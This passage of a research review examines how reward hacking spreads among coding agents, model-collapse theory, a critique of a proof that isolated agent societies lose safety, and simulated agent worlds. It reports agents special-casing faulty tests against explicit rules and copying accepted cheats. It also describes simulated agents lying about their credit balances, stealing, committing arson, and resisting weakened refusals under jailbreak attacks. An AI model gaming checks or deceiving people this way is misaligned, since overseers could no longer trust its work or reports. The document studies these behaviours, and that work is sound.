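Agents at work usually see more than a list of opinions, including work that has apparently passed a check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when that work is a reward hack, meaning that it passes the check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each "agent" is one session that submitted work, so a team member that worked for three rounds counts three times. About 80% of the sessions used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

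Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents from altering the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

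In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's previous submissions. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Most of the increase seems to have come from one badly worded sentence in the instructions rather than from teamwork. The sentence explained that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

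After that, cheating spread quickly. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect, because a team with no cheater by the second round may simply have had a less tempting problem. Experiments in which Vaid planted the cheat avoid that difficulty:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
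|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and a single example produced most of it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

That exception is weak evidence about Claude models in general. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then showed their code to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied the cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Whether a model copies a cheat seems to depend on the kind of cheat and the setting as well as on the model's developer.

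### Permission or a working method?

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that the cheat is allowed and how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents records of the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it far more often when it was labelled accepted than when it was labelled rejected or had no verdict. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. So apparent permission matters, but most agents still copied a cheat labelled rejected, which suggests that the method itself was useful to them.

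An AI reviewer that could read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this did not solve the problem. The cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. It is hard to tell how many of the 59 had learned from the cheat they saw, because 34% is well above the 7% for agents working alone but below the 44% for lone agents that had read only the sentence about acceptance. Vaid did not test deleting rejected work from the record, which seems the obvious next step.

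Whether an accepted cheat comes from a teammate may not matter very much. When Vaid presented one as a teammate's work, all 84 agents cheated. When Vaid presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 did. This resembles the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found in single agents with stored examples. A persistent agent with one accepted cheat in its memory could be nearly as likely to cheat as an agent with a dishonest teammate.

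Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the record had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it. In another test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning placed beside an honest agent's code in the record, rather than in the chat, had almost no effect.

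### Did the habit last?

Cheating carried over to new work while the earlier conversation was still in the agent's context. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty.

The difference nearly disappeared when fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes. Of these agents, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen a cheat, and 32% if it had not. The habit seems to have spread mostly through the full transcript rather than the notes. Memory consolidation can destroy useful lessons, but here it may have helped by leaving out a bad one. However, this was only a single handover, and notes that recorded the cheat as a successful technique could increase cheating instead.

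Hu and colleagues tracked cheating through longer chains, in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing code. On their full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating often persisted after its original source had left the chain. In some chains it became more common, and the code came with more persuasive justifications for the cheat.

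### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to track how cheating spreads through a larger population. Each agent could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round, but no label showed which code had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

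The planted cheater can't have started all of the cheating. Its six neighbours made up at most about 3% of the agents that were free to choose, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round must have had another reason. One possible reason is that they saw honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty. The gap between 44% and 2% probably also reflects circumstances that neighbours shared, since cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds and where nobody posted warnings.

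The networks also worked on two programming problems, and cheating spread on only one. On the other, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. So a single cheat can spread through a large network, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

### Which experiments follow change over time?

Much of the evidence on cheating comes from experiments that compare agents that saw different records and then submitted work once. These experiments are good for identifying causes but can't show whether behaviour keeps changing. The naming and opinion experiments follow populations over time, as do a few of Vaid's.

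| Experiment | What it tracks | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka, made-up labels | Agreement on a label | 30 rounds |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues, letters | Agreement, and attempts to overturn it | About 15 rounds to agree, 30 for most attempts |
| Flint and colleagues, word pairs | Agreement in simulated populations | Up to 1,000 rounds |
| De Marzo and colleagues, opinions | Positions before, during and after outside pressure | Until some time after the pressure ends |
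| Hu and colleagues, chains | Cheating from one agent to the next | Several handovers |
| Vaid, teams | Cheating | 3 rounds |
| Vaid, networks | Cheating | 5 rounds |
| Vaid, new problem | Whether the habit carries over | 2 problems |
| Vaid, most other experiments | Differences between conditions | 1 submission |

The rise in cheating from 11% to 30% in Vaid's networks is the closest of these results to behavioural drift in a working population. The experiment lasted five rounds, too few to show whether cheating would have levelled off, taken over or died out. Flint and colleagues ran much longer simulations, but they replaced live models with a fixed table and a memory of five rounds. Their agents therefore could not accumulate bad notes or lose old ones, as agents in a months-long deployment can.

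## Does model collapse apply to agents?

Model collapse can happen when developers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models wrote. Most deployed agents have frozen weights, so their models can't collapse this way. But agents read and rewrite one another's text, and a few systems retrain on it, so parts of the theory may still apply.

### How copies of copies lose information

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is sampling error, which is enough on its own to produce collapse. Imperfect training methods and models that can't represent the data exactly also contribute.

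Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 500 documents, and developers train its successor on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model can learn about the disease. Any kind of document can be lost this way in any generation, so eventually only one kind remains. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. Tanaka's agents settle on a name by chance in the same way, but through conversation rather than training.

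Numerical data also become less varied. Take a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², draw *n* values from it, and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. The next generation's values come from the new curve. Its variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean, *x̄*:

(1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *μ*)² − (*x̄* − *μ*)²

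On average, the first term on the right equals *σ*² and the second equals *σ*²/*n*. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*), and after *t* generations it is

*σ*² × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

With *n* = 100 values per generation, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With a million, 99.99% remains. This kind of narrowing is therefore slight unless the samples are small or there are many generations.

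Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses a variance estimate that corrects for this average loss, but they proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1 because the errors multiply. If the variance halves in one generation and grows by half in the next, the average change is zero, but 75% of the original variance remains (0.5 × 1.5). A few runs with very large variance keep the average up while the variance shrinks in most runs. With *n* = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations under the corrected estimate, and about 13% under maximum likelihood. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter, rather than the average across runs, because a developer trains only one series of models.

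Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They trained each generation on text produced by the previous one and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. The first model scored 34. When they kept none of the original data, later models scored 20 to 28 points higher. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

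### Keeping the original data

That last result points to the main reply. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier studies threw away the old data at every generation, whereas data on the internet accumulate. They compared the two policies in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy data. If *c* is the first model's error, the error at generation *g* is

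replacing: *c* × *g*

accumulating: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*g*²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the data accumulate, the batch added at generation *g* makes up only 1/*g* of the total, and because the error is squared, its noise contributes only 1/*g*².

A larger dataset alone does not have this effect. If developers discard the old data but generate a bigger synthetic set each time, the terms shrink only as 1/*g*, so the total keeps growing.

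| Policy | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 × *c* | 100 × *c* | No limit |
| Replace the data with ever larger synthetic sets | 2.9 × *c* | 5.2 × *c* | No limit, but slow growth |
| Keep everything and add to it | 1.55 × *c* | 1.63 × *c* | At most 1.64 × *c* |

These are averages, but *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar result for individual runs of linear regression. Replacing the data leads to collapse with probability 1, and keeping all of it prevents collapse with probability 1.

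Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose over the generations when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. In image models, error still rose slowly with accumulation, and the generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Keeping the original data can therefore limit the average error while some less common content still disappears.

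### What researchers still dispute

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

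Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their real data. They still regard the loss of rare content as a serious threat. This seems the right emphasis for agents too, since an agent can lose the knowledge it needs for unusual cases while its average performance holds up.

There is also a disagreement of substance about how much synthetic data is safe. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved something much more hopeful for normal distributions. In their setup, each new batch mixes real and synthetic values, nobody can tell which are which, and all the data accumulate. The fitted curve approaches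 the true one exactly when

Σ (share of the new batch that is real) × (new batch's share of all the data) = ∞

With batches of equal size, any fixed share of real data satisfies this condition, however small.

The two results probably differ because the synthetic data come from different sources. Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic values come from the current model, so they improve as the model does. Flawed data from a fixed source don't improve, and adding more of them reinforces the flaw.

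Convergence can also be too slow to help. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, accuracy improves at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. At 90% synthetic, halving the squared error of the estimated mean takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. Collapse is still avoidable in the limit at 99%, but no developer could collect that much data.

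For large language models, the kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training and found that rephrased versions of natural text mostly helped. Textbook-style text written from scratch often hurt performance, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. It would therefore be wrong to rule out all synthetic data or to assume that mixing in real data always makes it harmless.

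### What carries over when weights are frozen

A population of agents with frozen weights can lose information that exists only in its own records, such as which supplier delivers late, why the agents rejected a plan, or which of them promised to do what. The agents can't forget how to write English or what a supplier is, however many bad notes they read, because that knowledge is stored in their weights.

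Memory consolidation resembles replacing the data, because agents discard the original and write each new summary from the last one. Keeping the raw records and adding summaries beside them resembles accumulating data. The theory therefore supports keeping an archive that agents can't overwrite. This fits the finding by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou that raw records usually helped agents more than rules drawn from them.

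The formulas don't transfer, though, because they assume random sampling, whereas a model writing a summary selects what to keep. It might preserve a rare but vital warning through a hundred rewrites, or drop a common fact in the first one because it looks unimportant. The 122-token rewrite that destroyed an agent's lessons in AppWorld was far more abrupt than anything in the normal-distribution example. An archive also helps only if the agent consults it.

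Shared documents and conventions can narrow in a similar way. If agents write new plans by imitating those already in a folder, the group may lose any approach that none of those plans use. But a frozen model, unlike the successor model in the disease example, may suggest the approach again unprompted. The loss is more likely to last when the approach came from outside the model, such as a method a human taught the group in week one.

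Some populations will contain both frozen and retrained agents. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a population as a network, with an arrow from each model to any model that trains on its output. Natural data counts as a stable source, and so does any model that doesn't update. A model collapses if it receives data from models that have no path back to a stable source. In one example, a model trains only on its own output and collapses. A second model learns from both that model and a stable source, and it collapses too. A model that learns only from stable sources does not collapse, and neither does another that learns from it.

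Operators therefore need to do more than give every retrained agent some good data, because one closed loop elsewhere in the group can spoil the data of every agent downstream. Frozen agents can act as stable anchors, but one with a mistaken belief will supply the same mistake in every round.

Wu and colleagues also cite work suggesting that models that all learn from one another can become both more accurate and more alike. Using different models may slow this loss of variety. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports this for retrained models, although the benefit seems to hold only up to a point.

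### Training on agents' posts

When developers do train on agent output, the original theory applies directly. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested this with posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment. They collected about 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days and used them to fine-tune (further train) Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at three strengths. These differed in the number of passes through the data and in how much of the model could change during training. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts.

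They then gave the models TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model picks the true answer over common misconceptions. Another model rated their answers to open questions for alignment with human values, on a scale up to 100.

| Training data | Strength | TruthfulQA, single correct answer | Alignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 36.6% | 93.1 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
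| Moltbook | High | 18.7% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3% | 75.0 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4% | 86.9 |

Judging by the Reddit rows, most of the damage seems to come from training on social media posts in general. Brach and colleagues draw that conclusion and call Moltbook "more of a harmless slopocalypse". Without the Reddit rows, the results would look like strong evidence that agent-written text damages models.

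The scores fall steadily with stronger training on Moltbook but not on Reddit. At the highest strength, the gap between the two is 2.7 percentage points, or about 22 of the test's 817 questions, which is too small to conclude much from one model. The test may also have reached its floor, because random guessing would score a little over 20%. Two datasets could do quite different amounts of harm and still produce scores like these. The alignment ratings are even noisier, with margins of error of 15 to 17 points at medium strength for both datasets.

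The experiment also involved only one round of training. Model collapse comes from repetition, so a proper test would use the fine-tuned models to run new agents, train the next models on those agents' posts, and repeat this for several generations. A single round can show whether agent-written text is unusually bad training material, but not whether its faults would build up.

### The claim that isolated agent societies can't stay safe

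*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that if a society of agents keeps improving itself while completely isolated from human input, it will inevitably become less safe than it was at the start.

Their argument starts with an ideal distribution of outputs, *π*\*, which gives each possible output the probability it should have under human safety standards. Let Θ₀ be the starting state of all the agents and *D*₁ the text they generate in the first round. The agents retrain on *D*₁ to reach state Θ₁, then generate *D*₂, and so on:

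*π*\* → Θ₀ → *D*₁ → Θ₁ → *D*₂ → Θ₂ → …

Each step depends only on the one before it, so after the start nothing new about human standards can enter. Wang and colleagues then apply the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem about such chains:

*I*(*π*\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*π*\*; Θₜ)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because processing a message can't add information about its source.

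But the sign is "less than or equal to", so the inequality rules out a gain in information but doesn't require a loss. Suppose designers choose one of two codes of conduct by tossing a fair coin and give it to the agents. The agents' state then holds one bit of information about the choice, and how much of it remains after a given number of rounds depends only on the rate of copying errors. If the agents copy the code perfectly every round, they still have the full bit after 1,000 rounds. If each copy has a 1% chance of switching to the other code, only about 0.01 bits remain after 100 rounds.

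The coin toss also shows that the paper's definition is missing a source of uncertainty. Mutual information can be positive only if both quantities are uncertain, but Wang and colleagues define *π*\* as one fixed distribution. The mutual information is therefore zero in every round, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. One could repair the definition by treating human standards as uncertain, with some probability for each version they might take.

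Even the repaired version would measure the wrong thing, because having information about a standard is different from obeying it. Agents that always did the opposite of what their code required would still carry the full bit of information, since an observer could work out the code from their behaviour. Conversely, agents that lost track of which code they were given could still behave safely if both codes forbade the same harmful acts.

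### Do the later theorems repair the argument?

The rest of the proof is more convincing because it relies on sampling error instead of mutual information. If the agents produce a certain kind of output with probability *p* and retrain on *N* outputs, the chance that this kind is missing from the training data is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the same calculation as in the rare-disease example, with safe behaviour as the rare content. It is reasonable to worry that safe behaviour could be lost this way, because a population that seldom receives dangerous requests will seldom produce refusals, so its training data may contain hardly any.

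Wang and colleagues measure the distance from the safety standard with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *π*\*(*z*) log [*π*\*(*z*) / *Pₜ*(*z*)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs *z*, and *Pₜ*(*z*) is the probability of *z* under the agents' training distribution in round *t*. *D* is zero when the two distributions match and becomes large when the agents rarely produce an output that is likely under the standard.

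The proof that *D* grows requires safe behaviour to become less likely whenever it is missing from the training data. For this step, Wang and colleagues assume that if nothing similar to a behaviour appears in a round's data, its expected probability shrinks by at least a fixed proportion, apart from a small error term. That may often be true, but it is most of what the theorem was supposed to establish. A model can also keep a behaviour that is missing from its latest training data, because related examples support it or because training changes the relevant weights very little.

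The main theorem also covers only a late stage of the process. It applies when a kind of safe output has a substantial probability under the standard but the agents produce it, or anything similar, at most about once per round of training data. For example, if the standard calls for a certain warning in 5% of replies and the agents retrain on 10,000 outputs, about 500 should contain the warning. The theorem would apply only after that number had fallen to about one. It describes how a nearly lost behaviour might vanish, but not why a safe population would come so close to losing it.

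The last step also has a gap. In the proof, a lower bound on *D* rises if probability moves from safe to unsafe outputs, but *D* itself could stay the same or even fall while that bound rises. The paper's title describes safety as "always vanishing", but its final corollary is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards worse safety.

The setup matters more than any of these gaps, because every agent retrains in every round on only the latest batch of the population's own output. Collapse was already the expected result under this replacing policy. An isolated population could instead keep its original training data. In Turgeman and Tirer's version of the normal-distribution example, accumulating data keeps the expected variance at or above (1 − 2/*n*) of the original, even with no new real data. With *n* = 100 starting values, at least 98% remains after any number of generations.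 Variance isn't a measure of safety, but the example shows that isolation alone doesn't make unlimited loss inevitable.

A population could also keep a frozen copy of the original model and let the other agents train only on outputs that the copy approves. The copy would not degrade and would need no human input. This wouldn't guarantee safety, because the copy might approve harmful outputs that it failed to recognise. But the theorem assumes that every agent retrains, so it doesn't cover this population or ordinary agents with frozen weights.

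Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated physical system doesn't decrease. This works only as a metaphor, and an inconsistent one. They describe safety as a low-entropy state, but agents that repeat one stock reply also have very low entropy, and they treat that repetition as a failure. One remedy they propose is to keep entropy higher.

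### Two closed systems over 20 rounds

The experiments should be assessed separately from the proof. Wang and colleagues ran two self-improving systems for 20 rounds, using agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first, a questioner agent set problems for a solver agent, and each agent's results helped train the other through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries of the discussion in memory.

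After each round, the researchers tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack designed to get past a model's refusals. A judge scored how harmful the responses were from 1 (harmless) to 5. With reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 over the 20 rounds, a larger share of attacks succeeded, and TruthfulQA scores fell. In the memory-based system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but TruthfulQA scores fell more steeply.

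This is evidence of drift in two small systems, and the memory result is more relevant to agents that never retrain. It fits the earlier experiments in which stored mistakes and poor summaries made single agents worse. But the agents' defences were weak from the start and then got weaker. The attack was already getting harmful answers in the first measurements, with an average of 3.6 out of 5, so the experiment doesn't show that a safe society became unsafe.

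It also doesn't show that isolation was the cause, because neither system was compared with one that received human data or correction. Without the Reddit control in *The Moltbook Files*, damage that ordinary social media text also causes would have looked like a special effect of agent-written text. Similarly, reinforcement learning on any narrow task might have weakened the model's refusals just as much, with or without human input. The experiments don't test the theorem closely either, because the proof assumes that agents learn to imitate their own latest outputs, whereas one system learned from rewards and the other from stored summaries.

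A better experiment would start several copies of the same population and vary one thing at a time. One copy would train only on its latest output, another would also keep the original data, and a third would receive some new human data each round. If safety fell only in the first, the likely cause would be replacing the original data. If it fell in the first two but not the third, there would be much stronger evidence that isolation from new human data was the cause.

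Such a comparison could also test the remedies that Wang and colleagues propose but did not try, including an outside checker that removes bad data, regular comparisons with the original model, and returning to an earlier saved version when the agents have drifted too far. All three are sensible, and the last two need little human involvement if someone has kept the original. Another suggestion, deleting the oldest part of an agent's memory, looks riskier. The oldest records may be out of date, but the agents' own output has influenced them least, and the work on accumulating data suggests keeping such records.

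## What happened when simulated societies were left running?

Agents with frozen weights can still ruin their society by using up something they all need. Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so a full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Across the lake and two equivalent settings, the best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Adding a selfish newcomer to an established group cut this to 33.3%. Many weaker models used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other, so these collapses did not involve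 drift.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing test and got the same pattern of passes and failures. They also rewrote it so that the agents had to clear rubbish from a shared house, but kept the mathematics the same. The results suggest that the wording of a simulation can determine whether its society survives, since three of 12 models lasted the full year in the fishing version, while eight of 11 did so in every run of the rubbish version.

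Newer models do better, though not reliably. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the lake simulation with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The lake lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs, and in 75% when the agents could write and vote on binding laws, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often drafted laws to remove members, then voted those laws down. In a separate set of ballots, a removal law received 8% of votes when the ballot named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody.

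### How Emergence World worked

Emergence World was a much longer and more open-ended test. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five worlds of ten agents for 15 days each. Four worlds each used a single model for all their agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. All five worlds had the same roles, starting resources, tools, and schedule of weather and news.

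Each agent had three memory systems. A program logged events, actions and conversations in an episodic memory that the agent could search. The agent summarised its experiences in a diary, and a relationship record listed its allies and rivals and how far it trusted them. The program added material from all three to the prompt at every turn, so a grudge from day 2 could still influence an agent on day 10.

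The agents had more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. They could vote at the town hall, for example, where a proposal needed the support of 70% of all agents. A successful proposal could amend the constitution, add a tool or remove an agent. To stay alive, agents had to recharge their energy, which cost credits. They started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. They could also ask for credits or steal them.

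Akkil and colleagues describe the rules as explicit, but the prompts were inconsistent about crime. The tools for punching, stealing and arson all carried warnings that the act was illegal or criminal. Yet the prompt also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", while adding that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool was described as something to use only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The five articles of the starting constitution don't mention theft, violence or lying. Since every world had the same prompts, this can't explain why the worlds differed, but it may well have increased crime overall.

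### Survival did not depend on crime

The table combines the paper's figures with crime totals from the company's announcement, as quoted in Felton's *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World*. The proposal counts for the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds come from Gizmodo.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Messages or acts flagged as deception | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 29 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
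| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | 55–85% of votes in favour | 16 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 of 10, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% passed | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within 7 days | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 or 237 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected | 28 | 12 |

The Gemini world had by far the most crime, yet all its agents survived. Every agent died in two other worlds, including the GPT-5-mini world, which had almost no crime. A monitor that tracked only rule-breaking would have missed the GPT-5-mini extinction.

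More worlds collapsed than the paper's labels indicate. Akkil and colleagues define collapse as having fewer than half of the starting agents operational before the 15 days are up. The Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds all meet that definition, but they label only the Grok world a collapse. They label the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", although their definition of dysfunction requires an intact population, and the mixed world "complexity".

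The paper also says the five worlds reached distinct "attractor states", but it can't show this because all the worlds started the same way. A better test would start some Gemini worlds with friendly relationships and others with hostile ones, and check whether they ended up alike.

The 98% approval rate in the Claude world probably overstates how much the agents agreed. A proposal needed seven supporters out of ten, and the proposer counted as one, so it passed automatically after six more votes in favour. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped at the sixth vote. Up to three agents could have opposed a proposal without voting on it. Even so, the agents rejected very little. They passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and added 32 articles to the constitution over the run.

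### How the audit corrected the deception counts

Punches, thefts and arson are easy to count because agents use a separate tool for each, but there is no tool for lying. Akkil and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50, and it flagged 81 as deception. They then compared each flag with the credit ledger, which records every transfer, theft and reward, and with the logs of votes, proposals and actions.

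The audit confirmed 39 of the 81 flags, rejected 14, and could not settle 17. The other 11 came from the Claude world, where agents had spread false claims as part of declared experiments on how the population would react. The researchers set these aside because it's debatable whether they count as violations.

All 18 confirmed cases in the Claude world were a simple kind of fraud in which an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, although the ledger showed that it had credits left. The prompt displayed each agent's balance at every turn, so the agents probably knew they had credits. In the Grok world, an agent called Mira begged for a credit to avoid dying when it had about 15.

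The classifier wrongly flagged a Gemini agent for accusing another of theft and arson, although the ledger and the action log showed that the accusation was true. It also flagged honest offers to pay for votes as lies, and this error accounted for all four of its flags against Claude agents in the mixed world. An operator who punished agents based on these flags would have punished some for reporting crimes.

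Most attempts to buy votes failed. Agents in the Grok world alone made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote, but the audit found only two completed deals across all five worlds, and no completed bribes to harm a third agent. Counting suspicious messages would have greatly exaggerated the amount of corruption.

The audit could remove false alarms but could not find lies the classifier had missed. Failed calls to the classifier left up to 200 actions unexamined in each of the Claude and Grok worlds, and the classifier saw only the first 300 characters of an action's details. The classifier also came from the same model family as the Gemini agents it was judging. Half of the flags in the Gemini world concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute, unlike false claims about a balance, which are easy to check.

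The audit does not show that Claude was the most deceptive model, partly because the agents in its world had more time to lie. Ten agents over 15 days make 150 agent-days, so their 18 frauds come to 0.12 per agent-day. The Grok world had at most about 40 agent-days, so its four frauds come to at least 0.10. The audit does show that a population with no recorded crime can still contain repeated dishonesty.

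One of the confirmed falsehoods may have been an honest mistake. In the mixed world, the audit counted a claim about an agent called Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed. But the agents had passed a proposal to create Lux, and the town hall had marked it as implemented. Some of them then spent days preparing for Lux's arrival and wrote a welcome letter. An agent could have repeated the error because it trusted the town hall's record.

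### Did the single-model worlds drift?

The most detailed published evidence on drift is a daily count of everything the classifier flagged, including crimes, attempted crimes and mentions of crimes. It covers 17 calendar dates, from 29 March to 14 April. The flags far outnumber actual crimes (1,018 against 683 in the Gemini world), so they are only a rough guide to changes over time.

#### Grok

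The log of the Grok world shows no peaceful period. Within hours of the start, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who hit back immediately. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The first fight broke out on the first evening, which is too early for that explanation to fit.

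alphai.cz (2026), a blog, reads the company's crime chart as showing two quiet days followed by an explosion on the third. The classifier's counts look different, with 51 flags on the first date, 93 on the second and 100 on the third. Completed crimes may have risen more sharply than flags, but the agents were already behaving badly at the start. This looks mostly like a fixed disposition that led to extinction. Thefts may have left victims unable to pay for energy, although the paper doesn't give the cause of each death.

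#### GPT-5-mini

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive. They also did little else. Only 23.5% of the buildings were visited by at least three agents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude world, and nobody voted. Extinction counts as collapse, but nothing suggests that the agents had once managed their energy well and then stopped. Checking the logs for whether agents recharged less often over time could settle this.

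#### Gemini

Akkil and colleagues describe crime in the Gemini world as accumulating almost linearly. If so, the crime rate was steady and the population did not drift.

The classifier's flags averaged 36 a day over the first seven dates and 73 a day over the last seven. The increase could be drift, but it could also be an artefact, because the classifier counted an agent's written memory of a theft as another violation, and agents have more crimes to remember as a run goes on. The agents may also have become more active. Completed crimes per action, calculated for each day, would be a better measure than either total.

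#### Claude

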